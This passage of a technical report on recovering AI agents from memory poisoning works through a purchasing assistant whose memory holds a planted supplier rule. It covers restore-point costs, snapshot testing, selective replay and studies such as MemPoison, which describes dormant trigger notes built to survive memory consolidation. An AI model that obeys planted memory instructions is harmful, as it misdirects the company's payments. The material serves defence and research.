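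## A worked choice of restore point when the infection date is unknown

ElephantAgent's auditor identified the infected step in all 10 short histories it examined. With weeks of real history, an investigator may only narrow the start of the infection down to a handful of days. The company then has to choose among restore points that might be infected, which it can do by estimating how likely the infection is to have begun on each day and how much restoring an infected memory would cost.

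### Why the date is hard to find

An infection can stay dormant. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious notes that the memory system retrieves only when a later request or document contains a particular trigger. On requests without the trigger, the infected agents answered about as accurately as clean ones, so ordinary use did not reveal the infection.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary use gradually removes such a note. After planting it, they ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged, updated or discarded entries.

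| What the memory system did | Attack success after 10 rounds | Attack success after 40 rounds | Correct ordinary answers after 10 rounds | Correct ordinary answers after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged entries | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updated entries | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgot entries | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

Merging harmed the legitimate memory more than the malicious note, reducing accuracy on ordinary questions by 12 percentage points and attack success by 4. The researchers had designed the note to survive this kind of processing, and a cruder one might lose its effect sooner. The plain notes in MemoryDojo, for example, had less effect in a memory full of harmless material. But an operator can't count on an infection disappearing by itself, and the first harmful action can easily come forty rounds of conversation after the infection arrives.

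A workplace assistant with a shared memory may pick up a malicious note from a colleague's message or a hijacked account, as well as from the documents and emails it reads. An attacker can use several of these routes at once, so the company needs to keep searching after it finds one source. If it finds a malicious document from day 8 and restores the memory from day 7, for example, it may bring back the same instruction from a chat message on day 3.

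When an agent replaces its conversation with a summary, it loses the evidence that could expose a false note. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, built a research agent that saves its plan and established facts as notes, then can clear its conversation and continue from the notes alone. The researchers altered some notes by hand during tasks at which the agent had otherwise succeeded. When they changed a fact while the search results behind it were still in the conversation, the agent often noticed the contradiction. When they changed a fact that the agent had saved before clearing its conversation, it never recovered. The agent also accepted a plan altered right after planning, because it had not yet gathered any evidence to compare with the plan.

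This was an informal test without success rates, and nobody attacked the agent, but the explanation should still hold for an infected memory. Once the conversation is gone, the model has the false statement and nothing that contradicts it. An investigator can still check the statement if the system keeps the original conversations elsewhere, as OpenHands does when it summarises. Zhu and colleagues suggest saving each fact with a pointer to its evidence so that the agent can recheck it later. The pointer would also help to date an infection.

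### Tracing an order back to its source

Administrators of ordinary computers have a similar problem after a break-in, when they may find a suspicious file without knowing how the intruder got in. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes BackTracker, a tool that records which programs and files affect one another, then works backwards from the suspicious file to everything that could have influenced it.

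The same method works on a log of an agent's notes. Suppose the purchasing assistant's log contains these events:

| Event | What the assistant read | What it then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email about suppliers | A rule to buy toner from whoever offers same-day dispatch |
| 2 | Halden's price list | A price note |
| 3 | The dispatch rule | A supplier note naming Brightline |
| 4 | The price note | A monthly cost report |
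| 5 | The supplier note | An order to Brightline |
| 6 | Brightline's brochure | A telephone number in the supplier note |

The investigator starts from the order in event 5 and reads the log from the end:

1. Event 6 changed the supplier note, but only after the order, so the investigator ignores it.
2. Event 5 shows that the order depended on the supplier note. From here on, any earlier change to that note matters.
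3. Event 4 produced a report that did not affect the order.
4. Event 3 shows that the supplier note depended on the dispatch rule.
5. Event 2 changed only the price note, which played no part in the order.
6. Event 1 shows that the dispatch rule came from the email.

The remaining chain runs from the email through two notes to the order, so it includes the dispatch rule that a search for Brightline's name would miss.

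King and Chen tried BackTracker on real attacks against computers they had set up as bait, and in each case it highlighted the intruder's entry point. Its logging slowed a demanding workload by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of data a day. This overhead is modest, but BackTracker treats each running program as a single object. A useful log for an agent has to record individual notes, because an agent usually reads and writes all its notes through one program, and BackTracker's graph could therefore include almost every document the agent had read.

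Even a detailed log shows only what could have influenced the order. For an agent like Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of every session, a trace would probably leave many candidate documents, and the investigator would have to read each one and judge how suspicious it is.

### The expected cost of each restore point

In the earlier examples, the malicious note reached the purchasing assistant on day 4. Suppose now that the company doesn't know the date, and that tracing has narrowed the possible sources to suspicious documents from days 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Based on their senders and contents, the investigator estimates a 50% chance that the infection began on day 6, 25% for day 8, 15% for day 5, and 5% each for days 3 and 9.

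Let $T$ be the day of infection and $w_d$ the value of the legitimate work that the assistant saved on day $d$. Let $C$ be the cost of restoring an infected memory. The expected cost of restoring the snapshot from the end of day $k$ is

$$\mathrm{cost}(k) = \sum_{d=k+1}^{10} w_d + C \cdot P(T \le k).$$

The sum is the work that the rollback discards. The other term is the cost of restoring an infected memory, multiplied by the chance of doing so. The example rests on these assumptions:

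- Each day's work is worth 1, including day 10, so the sum equals $10-k$.
- An infection remains in every snapshot from the day it begins.
- The cost $C$ is the same for every infected snapshot. It covers the bad orders until someone notices again, and the second investigation and recovery.
- The company removes the malicious document before restarting the assistant, so a clean memory stays clean.
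- On day 0, the memory already held notes worth 50 days of work. Erasing everything would therefore cost 60.

If replacing a day's notes takes €200 of staff time, $C = 20$ means restoring an infected memory would cost the company €4,000. The table shows the expected cost of every restore point for three values of $C$.

| Restored day | Chance that infection began that day | Chance that the snapshot is infected | Work lost | Cost at $C=20$ | Cost at $C=40$ | Cost at $C=100$ |
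|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 4 | 18 | 32 | 74 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 3 | 17 | 31 | 73 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 2 | 21 | 40 | 97 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 | 21 | 41 | 101 |

At $C = 20$, day 4 is the best restore point, with an expected loss of $6 + 20 \times 0.05 = 7$. Restoring day 5, the last snapshot before the most likely infection date, would save one more day of work but raise the risk of infection from 5% to 20%, for an expected loss of $5 + 20 \times 0.20 = 9$.

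Moving the restore point forward by one day saves that day's work but adds an expected loss of $C$ times the chance that the infection began that day. At $C = 20$, each extra day of work justifies at most 5 percentage points of additional risk. Day 4 is always a better restore point than day 3 because no suspicious document arrived on day 4, so the company keeps that day's work at no extra risk.

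Days 2 and 4 are equally good restore points at $C = 40$. Above that, day 2 is best because it is certain to be clean. Between about 7 and 40, day 4 is best, so the company needs only a rough estimate of $C$. Below 6.25, leaving the infected memory in place is better than any rollback, though few companies would accept doing so.

The company can also lower $C$ by having its payment system reject orders to suppliers outside an approved list, so that an infected memory does less damage. Lowering $C$ from 100 to 20 would move the best restore point from day 2 to day 4 and save two days of work.

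The choice between days 2 and 4 depends on the 5% chance that the infection happened on day 3. At $C = 100$, the two days would have equal costs if that chance were 2%. Ruling out the day 3 document would lower the best cost from 8 to 6. Another hour spent checking this unlikely document may therefore be worth more than an hour spent confirming the leading suspect from day 6.

The least realistic assumption is probably that every day's notes are equally valuable, since later tasks depend on some notes far more than on others. If the assistant had saved nothing useful on days 3 and 4, restoring to day 2 would lose only 6 and would be the best choice even at $C = 20$.

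### Testing a snapshot before restoring it

The company can examine a snapshot before deciding. Suppose it has a test that finds an infection 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Before the test, the snapshot of day 5 has a 20% chance of being infected. If the test finds nothing, that chance becomes

$$P(T \le 5 \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.80} \approx 0.048.$$

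The numerator is the chance that the snapshot is infected and the test misses it. The denominator adds the 80% chance that the snapshot is clean. At $C = 20$, the cost of restoring day 5 falls from 9 to 5.95. Day 4 also looks safer after this result, but its cost falls only to 6.24, so day 5 is now the best choice.

If the test does find an infection, it must have begun on day 3 or day 5. The chance that it began on day 3 is now 25%, which raises the cost of restoring day 4 to 11. The company should restore day 2 instead, at a cost of 8. The test finds nothing 84% of the time and finds an infection 16% of the time, so the average cost with the test is

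$0.84 \times 5.95 + 0.16 \times 8 \approx 6.28$.

This is 0.72 days less than the 7 days without a test. At €200 a day, the company should pay no more than about €144 for the test.

It also matters which snapshot the company tests. The infection most likely began on day 6, but testing only that day's snapshot saves the company nothing, because day 4 remains the best restore point whether or not the test finds an infection. Testing the day 5 snapshot is useful because the result can change the choice.

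Real detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a snapshot test had the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured for Falco, which caught 43 of 55 attacks and flagged 21 of 60 normal runs. After a clean result on day 5, there would still be a 7.7% chance that the snapshot was infected, and day 4 would be a slightly better choice than day 5. After an alarm, the day 5 snapshot would still be more likely clean than infected, but day 4 would again be the best choice. Testing day 5 would therefore be worthless at $C = 20$, because neither result would change the choice, even though this test catches nearly as many infections as the one in the example.

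### Searching the snapshots by halves

A company with many snapshots can use binary search to avoid testing all of them. It starts with a snapshot known to be clean and a later one known to be infected, and tests the one halfway between. If the test finds an infection, the company searches the earlier half next, and otherwise it searches the later half. It repeats this until a snapshot that passed is directly before one that failed, then restores the one that passed. Git's "bisect" command uses the same method to find the change that introduced a software bug.

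This takes at most four tests between day 0 and day 9. With 1,000 versions, which ChronoMem might save, it takes at most ten.

The search depends on every test result being correct. Suppose the infection began on day 5. With a perfect test and midpoints rounded down, the search finds day 4 clean, day 6 infected and day 5 infected, so the company restores day 4. Now suppose the test misses the infection on day 6. The search moves to the later half and finds day 7 infected. The infection then appears to have begun on day 7, so the company restores the infected snapshot from day 6. The search never tests day 5, because it treats every snapshot before a clean result as clean.

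If misses are independent, a search using the 80% test and the example's probabilities ends at an infected snapshot 22% of the time. At $C = 20$, the search has an average cost of about 8.8, so the company would do better to restore day 4 without testing, at a cost of 7. A perfect test would lower the search's average cost to 4.65.

The company can avoid much of this loss by using the test results to update the probabilities instead of following the search's answer. In the failed search above, the tests found nothing on days 4 and 6 but found an infection on day 7. No suspicious document arrived on day 7, so the infection must have been present on day 6 and the test of day 6 must have missed it. The chance that the infection arrived on day 6 is now about 76%, compared with 23% for day 5 and 1.5% for day 3. Day 4 is then the best restore point, with a loss of about 6.3.

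Repeating the same test may reveal little more. If the malicious note reads like company policy, a detector that looks for commands will probably miss it in every snapshot, however many times it runs. A different kind of test is more likely to catch the note, such as having a buyer read the supplier entries or having a program compare the payment accounts with the company's bank records.

### Refusing to restore rejected copies

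A recovery program can automatically exclude every copy that failed a check. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares this rule with always restoring the newest copy. In a typical case, an agent edits a document and saves version A, which passes a check, and then version B, which fails. When a later step goes wrong, the program has to choose which version to restore.

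In 12 scripted scenarios, the newest version had been approved, and both rules chose it. In four others, the check or the policy had rejected the newest version. The restore-newest rule still chose it all four times, while the exclusion rule chose the approved version. The researchers then tested both rules on 20 documents from which a language model had removed a required phrase, heading, citation or number. The exclusion rule chose the approved version in all 20 cases, and the restore-newest rule chose it in none.

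With either rule, all 20 of these runs restored the chosen file exactly and ended with a document that passed the check. When the wrong file was chosen, a model repaired it after the restore, so the finished document did not reveal the mistake. The mistake could be harder to correct in an infected memory, because nobody may know that the memory needs repair. The purchasing assistant could order paper correctly for weeks while its restored memory still contained the instruction to buy toner from Brightline.

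The perfect scores follow from the design of the experiment. The researchers supplied the checks, which looked for exact text, and kept only the altered documents that failed them, so they did not test a malicious version that passes. If the check had missed the fault in version B, both rules would have restored version B.

The exclusion rule can lead to a high average cost when the check is imperfect. Suppose the purchasing company tests its snapshots with the 80% test, starting from day 8, and restores the first one that passes. If the misses are independent, it restores an infected snapshot 42% of the time, and the average cost at $C = 20$ is about 12. This is worse than binary search because the company usually tests more infected snapshots, and the test could miss any of them. The company should therefore exclude snapshots that fail, but still compare the expected costs of those that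 pass.

In both document experiments, the program relied on the approval it had recorded when it saved each version. For a memory infection, that approval may be out of date. A reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with Brightline on day 5, but by day 10 the company knows what to look for, so it should rerun the check on every snapshot it considers restoring.

Zhang and Liu tested decisions at the time of failure in a separate experiment with 18 cases. The program had to continue when a valid approval required it, and stop when every approval had expired or an earlier action might already have had an effect outside the agent. It decided correctly in all 36 runs, 24 of which required it to stop. The researchers had supplied the rules and the facts, so this shows that the program followed its instructions. The option to stop is still useful, because if the company trusts none of its snapshots,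 it can keep the assistant switched off and take orders by hand until the investigation is finished.

The researchers also changed the rules by replacing a component on the agent's side with one that permitted extra actions. The verifier accepted the run when it took its copy of the rules from that component, but rejected it when it used a copy saved before the component started. By the time of the rejection, the action had already taken effect. The purchasing company should likewise keep its list of approved snapshots where the assistant cannot change it.

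### How long to keep snapshots

The company can restore only a snapshot it still has, so the table shows the best remaining choice after it has deleted its older ones.

| Oldest snapshot kept | Best choice at $C=20$ | Best choice at $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 or earlier | Day 4, cost 7 | Day 2, cost 8 |
| Day 3 or 4 | Day 4, cost 7 | Day 4, cost 11 |
| Day 5 | Day 5, cost 9 | Day 5, cost 25 |
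| Day 6 or 7 | Day 7, cost 17 | Erase the memory, cost 60 |

Deleting the snapshots of days 0 to 2 raises the best cost from 8 to 11 at $C = 100$, but does not change it at $C = 20$, where the company would restore day 4 anyway. Old snapshots are therefore most valuable to companies whose agents can do serious damage. In the last row, restoring day 7 would cost 73 at $C = 100$, so the company would do better to erase everything, including the notes from before day 0.

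The company must keep at least one snapshot older than the detection delay, or it will have no clean one to restore. If it keeps only the snapshots from days 3 to 9, there is a 5% chance that all of them are infected.

The company can cover a longer period with the same number of copies by spacing them out. In the example, three snapshots from days 0, 4 and 9 give a best cost of 7 at $C = 20$ and 10 at $C = 100$. The seven snapshots from days 3 to 9 do no better at $C = 20$ and give a best cost of 11 at $C = 100$. A company could keep daily copies for a week, weekly copies for two months and monthly copies for a year, which is about 27 copies in total. After a long-hidden infection, however, the newest clean copy may be up to a month older than necessary.

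### How replay changes the choice

The example so far assumes that the company loses everything the assistant learned after the restore point. Replaying trusted events from a log recovers part of that, so the company loses less by choosing an older restore point.

Suppose replay recovers 60% of the lost work and never brings the infection back. At $C = 20$, the expected loss is now $0.4 \times 6 + 1 = 3.4$ from restoring day 4 and $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ from restoring day 2, so the best restore point moves from day 4 to day 2. More generally, if replay recovers a share $r$ of the work, day 2 is better than day 4 whenever $C$ is greater than $40(1-r)$. At $C = 20$, day 2 is better if replay recovers more than half of the work.

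The company might also replay the malicious document by mistake. Let $q$ be the chance that this happens after it restores a clean snapshot. The expected cost becomes

$$(1-r)(10-k) + C\,[\,P(T \le k) + (1-P(T \le k))\,q\,].$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $C = 20$, replay is worthwhile if $q$ is below about 19%. At $C = 100$, $q$ must be below about 5%, because restoring day 2 without replay has a loss of 8 and no risk of infection. These figures leave out the staff time needed to select and check the events.

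A company whose agent could do serious damage may therefore be better off replaying less. Suppose the buyers' own entries make up 30% of the lost work and carry no risk. At $C = 100$, restoring day 2 and replaying only these entries costs 5.6. Replaying suppliers' documents as well might raise the recovered share to 60%, but if doing so had a 3% chance of bringing the infection back, the cost would rise to 6.2.

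Recovery can also start from the current state and undo the harmful changes. Taser, a system for ordinary computers described in *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, recovers files this way after an intrusion. If the company does this with its agent's memory and overlooks a malicious change, the infection remains, whereas overlooking a legitimate event when starting from a clean snapshot loses some work.

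## An experiment on what rollback keeps and what it loses

The worked example assumed that each day's notes had the same value and that replay could recover 60% of them. How much a company actually recovers depends on what the notes contained and what other records it has. Three recent experiments measured how well an agent's legitimate memory survives a repair.

### Four kinds of lost memory

If the purchasing company rolls its assistant back to day 3, it discards everything the assistant has saved since. It can recover some of this from transcripts (the full records of conversations and tool calls) if it stores them outside the memory, and it can ask people again for other items.

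| What is lost | Example | Can transcripts restore it? | Can someone supply it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Halden's new toner price | Yes, and so can the original price list | Yes, Halden can resend the list |
| User preferences | A buyer wants deliveries before noon | Yes, if the buyer said so to the assistant | Usually, if someone knows to ask |
| Learned procedures | Halden's order form rejects reference numbers with spaces | Only if a model works out the lesson again from the failed attempts | Usually not, because only the assistant ever noticed |
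| Task progress | Six of ten suppliers have received a request for prices | Yes, from the record of sent messages | Partly, by contacting the suppliers |

Facts are the easiest to restore, unless their source has changed. Preferences are harder if the assistant inferred them. For example, it may have noticed that a buyer always rejects the cheapest paper, although the buyer never said so and might not think to mention it. The assistant can infer this again from past orders, but it may make several unwelcome suggestions first.

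Without transcripts, the assistant relearns a lost procedure only after making the same mistake again. The record of task progress soon loses its value, but it may matter most in the first hours after a rollback, because without it the assistant could send the six requests a second time.

A rollback also reverses deletions. If a buyer asked the assistant on day 6 to forget a home address, restoring the memory from day 3 brings the address back. The company should search the transcripts for such requests and carry them out again before restarting the assistant.

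### Five ways to recover the same memory

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, compared several recovery methods on an agent that searches and reads documents in a folder. The test consists of eight task chains, each with four sessions:

1. The agent reads a malicious document, and the instruction enters its memory.
2. The agent does ordinary work and saves more legitimate information. The recovery takes place after this session.
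3. The agent receives a harmless task. The attack counts as successful if the agent opens a restricted file or reveals a secret.
4. The agent receives a question that tests whether it still remembers a legitimate fact.

Uyar ran the chains with two memory designs. In retrieval memory, the agent saves separate notes and searches them later. In the other, it keeps one rolling summary, which it rewrites as it goes. Every note and summary carries the identifiers of the items it came from, so a program can find everything derived from the malicious document.

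The experiment included five recovery methods:

- **Root delete** starts from the malicious source. Uyar doesn't specify which notes it removes, but groups it with the methods that discard everything carried over from earlier sessions.
- **Full reset** empties the memory.
- **Revoke-only** withdraws every note derived from the malicious source and stops there.
- **Rollback** returns to an earlier checkpoint and then replays what came after it.
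- **Selective replay** withdraws the derived notes and reruns only the memory writes that produced them, without the malicious input. If it cannot do this safely, it switches to rollback.

Selective replay is an older idea from computer security. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) described Retro, a system that repairs a hacked computer by undoing the attacker's actions and rerunning the legitimate actions they had influenced.

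### The travel-policy case

In one chain, the agent reads a reference file which states that future questions about reimbursement should be answered from `restricted/vault.txt`. The memory system saves two notes: an instruction to consult the restricted file, and a harmless fact about the reimbursement tier for contractors. In the second session, the agent follows the malicious note and opens the restricted file.

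The operator then marks the reading of the reference file as suspicious. Selective replay withdraws four stored items derived from it and reruns two memory writes. In the third session, the agent consults the public travel policy. In the fourth, it still has the contractor fact and answers correctly.

Without recovery, the agent opens the restricted file again in the third session. It also fails the question in the fourth, although the contractor fact is still in memory. The test therefore measures whether the agent answers correctly, which an infection can prevent without removing the fact.

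### The results for explicit attacks

Uyar tested each attack in an explicit and a stealth version, for a total of 192 runs. The stealth attacks had little lasting effect even without recovery, so the useful comparison is among the explicit ones. Safety and retention results were the same with both memory designs.

| Method | Attack success after recovery | Legitimate state retained | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, rolling summary |
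|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Root delete | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke-only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Every recovery method stopped the attack. Root delete, full reset and revoke-only retained none of the legitimate state tested, while rollback and selective replay each retained 0.75 of it. That is six of eight chains, if each chain counts once.

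In the table, rollback stops the attack and retains legitimate state as well as selective replay does, although Uyar's abstract calls selective replay the only method that does both. The advantage of selective replay is that it takes fewer model calls on retrieval memory, 9 compared with 17 for rollback. Doing nothing also takes 8 calls, presumably because the last two sessions need them. If so, the recovery itself takes 1 call with selective replay and 9 with rollback, a proportionally larger difference than the totals suggest.

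This saving could grow as the history gets longer. If the purchasing assistant has made 300 memory writes since the restore point and 20 of them depend on the fraudulent document, a full replay repeats nearly all 300, while selective replay repeats about 20.

With rolling summaries, selective replay switched to rollback every time and saved nothing, because once the malicious instruction is in a summary, every later version may depend on it. A company that wants the option of selective replay should keep separate notes, or at least keep the source material for each summary.

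Uyar's rollback includes a replay, and the result would probably be much worse without one. The infection arrives in the first session, so a clean checkpoint contains little or nothing. Restoring that checkpoint without a replay would resemble a full reset, which retained nothing. The score of 0.75 is therefore evidence for replay, and a company that only restores a snapshot would probably keep less of what the agent learned after the infection.

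Revoke-only scored zero even though it withdraws only notes derived from the malicious source. The tested facts must have been among those notes, probably because the agent saved them while the malicious text was also part of its input. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to selectively forget poisoned memories, likewise describes malicious and legitimate content as so entangled that removing one can damage the other. If most notes in a large memory were unrelated to the attack, revoke-only would keep them.

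The table also has no result for an agent that was never infected. If such an agent answered all eight questions, the recovery lost a quarter of the legitimate state, but if it also answered only six, the recovery lost nothing.

### What the experiment assumes

Uyar gave the recovery program the malicious source, usually a single file. The company would first have to find it, which may be the hardest part of the work. Uyar argues that selective replay removes all influence of the malicious sources under four conditions:

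- All information that passes from one session to the next goes through recorded notes or summaries.
- The record of where each item came from is complete.
- The list of suspicious sources includes every malicious one. It may also include harmless ones.
- Rerunning a memory write on the same input always gives the same result.

If the company flags the document that named Brightline but misses an earlier email with the rule about same-day dispatch, the replay rebuilds that rule as legitimate memory. Language models don't reliably meet the last condition either. The second condition requires provenance, which most memory systems don't record. Munirathinam (2026) proposes *memorywire*, a common format for agent memory, and reports that provenance was the format's most useful feature for recovering a poisoned store, though this result comes from the author's own benchmark.

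The main experiment used a deterministic program in place of a language model. This makes the results repeatable, but they don't show how often a real model would leave out a fact or keep the malicious instruction when rewriting a note.

Uyar therefore repeated two of the chains with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, using retrieval memory and explicit attacks. Each chain ran three times without recovery and three times with selective replay. The attack succeeded in all six runs without recovery. It failed in all six with selective replay, and the agent answered every later question correctly. Even if the runs were independent, six recoveries out of six are compatible with selective replay failing as often as 39% of the time, and the runs covered only two cases. The live test did not include rollback. Uyar also reports that live runs with rolling summaries were unstable and that a larger model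 did not improve the results.

The agent could not send messages or make payments, so the experiment did not test side effects. Uyar published the paper on a personal website, apparently without peer review. It is best read as a small, clear demonstration that replay can recover facts that deletion loses, and its figure of 0.75 is not a reliable estimate for other agents.

### When repaired failures return

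*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* contains a larger test of selective replay, with 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. As in Uyar's experiment, the program received the faulty memories in advance. Besides poisoned entries, these included entries that were outdated or belonged to another user, and summaries that no longer matched the original facts.

Before rerunning the affected steps, the program checks whether each one also has support from an unaffected source, and keeps those that do. The strongest competing method used a language model to select what to repair, and recomputed more of the agent's work.

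| Result on the 150 cases | Selective replay | Repair judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer right after the repair | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| Failure returned when the agent used the memory again | 26.6% | 12.1% |

Selective replay preserved every legitimate memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but its repairs later failed more than twice as often. The percentages match whole numbers of cases if the second row counts only cases with a correct answer at first. On that reading, repairs failed in 34 of 128 cases with selective replay and 14 of 116 with the model's judgement. That leaves 94 cases that stayed repaired with selective replay and 102 with the model's judgement, so selective replay did worse in the longer run despite its better immediate score.

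The rule for withdrawing derived memories may be part of the cause. The program withdraws one only if it contains a specific detail from the faulty memory, such as a number, date or identifier, that no clean memory contains. In the purchasing example, the program would withdraw a note with Brightline's account number. It might keep a note that same-day dispatch matters more than price, and that note could lead the assistant back to Brightline.

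In a second test with 50 cases and several faults in each, selective replay gave a correct answer in 68.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. The failure later returned in 2 of the 34 cases it had repaired (5.9%). How often a failure returns evidently depends on the kind of task, so an operator should test the agent again some time after the recovery.

### Separate scores for removal and preservation

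*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can clean their own memory. Its 310 cases come from programming and science, daily life and office work. In each case, a malicious instruction enters a memory that already contains legitimate notes. The agent then receives a neutral request to repair its memory, without being told which note is malicious.

The benchmark checks the repaired memory separately for removal and preservation. Removal passes if the malicious content is gone or no longer has an effect, for example because the agent has corrected it. Preservation passes only if every required legitimate note is still there in substance. The researchers compared the memory before and after the repair, so an agent could not pass just by claiming to have deleted something.

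They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, each with four memory systems and three language models. On average, across the 24 combinations and counting only cases in which the infection had succeeded, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of infected cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content removed | 86.3% |
| All required legitimate notes preserved | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |
| Removed, but with the loss of legitimate notes | 30.2% |
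| Legitimate notes preserved, but malicious content still there | 6.4% |

About a third of the successful removals therefore damaged the legitimate memory. An operator who checked only whether the malicious note was gone would count all of them as complete recoveries.

The share of cases that passed both checks varied widely:

| Memory system | OpenClaw: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw: MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw: GPT-5.5 | Hermes: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes: MiniMax-M3 | Hermes: GPT-5.5 |
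|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own files | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8% | 55.7% | 86.7% | 32.2% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst result. With GPT-5.5, it passed in 93.3% of cases on OpenClaw but 24.0% on Hermes. Neither the memory system nor the model alone is therefore enough to predict how well an agent will recover, so a company has to test the combination it uses.

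Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran each case only once per combination. A language model judged most of the results, and it agreed with two human reviewers on 90.6% and 91.8% of a sample of 500 judgements, so roughly one verdict in eleven may be wrong. The repair began soon after the infection. After several weeks, the malicious content might have spread to other notes, making it harder to remove.

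A memory that has lost one required note fails the preservation check just as an empty one does, so the score doesn't measure how much an agent lost. The check also covers only notes from before the attack. A rollback to a snapshot made just before the infection would therefore pass both checks, even if it discarded a month of later work. A company needs to measure both damage to old memory during a repair, which the benchmark covers, and the loss of facts that the agent saved during and after the attack, which Uyar's experiment tests.

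### How rarely recovery is measured

*Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 have a rollback mechanism. None of those 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses and what resources it takes.

The count of 27 is approximate. When two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as containing a rollback. The count also combines works that restore stored memory with works that reverse half-finished tasks or outside actions such as payments. Even if the true count were twice as high, rollback would still be far rarer than retrieval.

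The survey covers works up to June 2026. The gap has narrowed a little since then, because *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, published in August, reports success, preserved memories and model calls together.

The survey's pilot test also shows why a single score can mislead. It checked whether agents avoided harm, such as revealing deleted information, and whether they fulfilled duties, such as recording a deletion. An agent with no memory passed all 41 checks for avoiding harm because it had nothing to reveal, but it passed none of the 15 checks on duties. It scored 77 over all 92 checks, while a working installation of Mem0 scored 73. A combined score for recovery could similarly reward a company for erasing everything.

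### Measuring a recovery before and after

A company can measure what its recovery procedure loses by practising on a copy of its agent. For the purchasing assistant, the exercise could run as follows:

1. Make two copies of the assistant in a test environment and disconnect every tool that can spend money or send messages.
2. Give both copies the same two weeks of recorded work. On a chosen day, also give one of them a harmless test document that tells it to prefer an invented supplier.
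3. Write 40 questions and small tasks with known answers, ten for each kind of memory. Include information from before and after the test document.
4. Give these to the uninfected copy and to an assistant with an empty memory. Keep only the ones that the uninfected copy passes and the empty assistant fails.
5. Recover the infected copy as the company would in a real incident. Record the staff time, the number of model calls and how long the assistant is out of service.
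6. Repeat the remaining questions, and give the assistant tasks that would reveal a preference for the invented supplier. Test for this preference again after another week of recorded work.

The fourth step removes questions that the assistant would fail anyway, and those it can answer without its memory, for example by looking up a price list. If $P$ is the set of remaining questions, the retained benign state is

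$$R = \frac{\text{number of questions in } P \text{ that the recovered assistant passes}}{\text{number of questions in } P}.$$

Suppose the uninfected copy passes 36 of the 40 questions, and the assistant with an empty memory also passes 4 of those. That leaves 32, and the recovered assistant passes 24 of them, so $R = 0.75$.

| Kind of memory | Questions counted | Passed after recovery |
|---|---|---|
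| Facts | 10 | 9 |
| User preferences | 8 | 6 |
| Learned procedures | 6 | 2 |
| Task progress | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

The rollback lost most of the learned procedures, which the overall score of 75% does not show. The company could respond by keeping the transcripts of failed attempts or by having the assistant save its procedures in a separate file that a person reviews.

The company should also separate the questions by date. Suppose 12 of the 32 concern notes from before the restore point, and the assistant passes all of those and 12 of the other 20. The company has then recovered 60% of the work done after the restore point. The worked example had to assume this share, $r$. In that example, with $r = 0.6$ and no risk of replaying the infection, day 2 is a better restore point than day 4 if restoring an infected memory would set the company back more than 16 days of work. If the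 share were only 30%, the threshold would be 28 days.

With 32 questions, a score of 75% could reflect a true value from a little under 60% to a little under 90%. The company should use more questions to compare two recovery methods, and repeat each question several times because the model's answers vary. It should also run the exercise with different detection delays, since a procedure that works one day after an infection may fail after a month.

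In a real incident, the company has no uninfected copy to compare against. It can still save the infected memory before restoring, list every entry written since the restore point, and sort those entries into the four kinds. After the recovery, the assistant's users can check a sample from each kind and mark which entries are back, which they had to supply again, and which nobody can reconstruct.

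## Restored agents that no longer match the outside world

The purchasing assistant has been placing orders and sending messages for ten days. If the company rolls its memory back to day 3, the orders the assistant has placed since then will still be on their way, its emails will still be in suppliers' inboxes, and other agents will still have the information it gave them. The restored assistant will have no record of any of this, so it may repeat an action or rely on a permission that has ended. Uyar's experiment did not test side effects.

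### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 12 systems for saving and restoring agents according to what they restore. Some restore only what the agent's framework manages, such as the conversation, task progress and memory. Others restore the project files, and a few restore a whole virtual machine, including running programs.

Let $K$ be the set of components that the snapshot covers. After a restore at time $t_r$, the agent resumes from the combination

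$$\hat{X} = \big( (s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r} \big).$$

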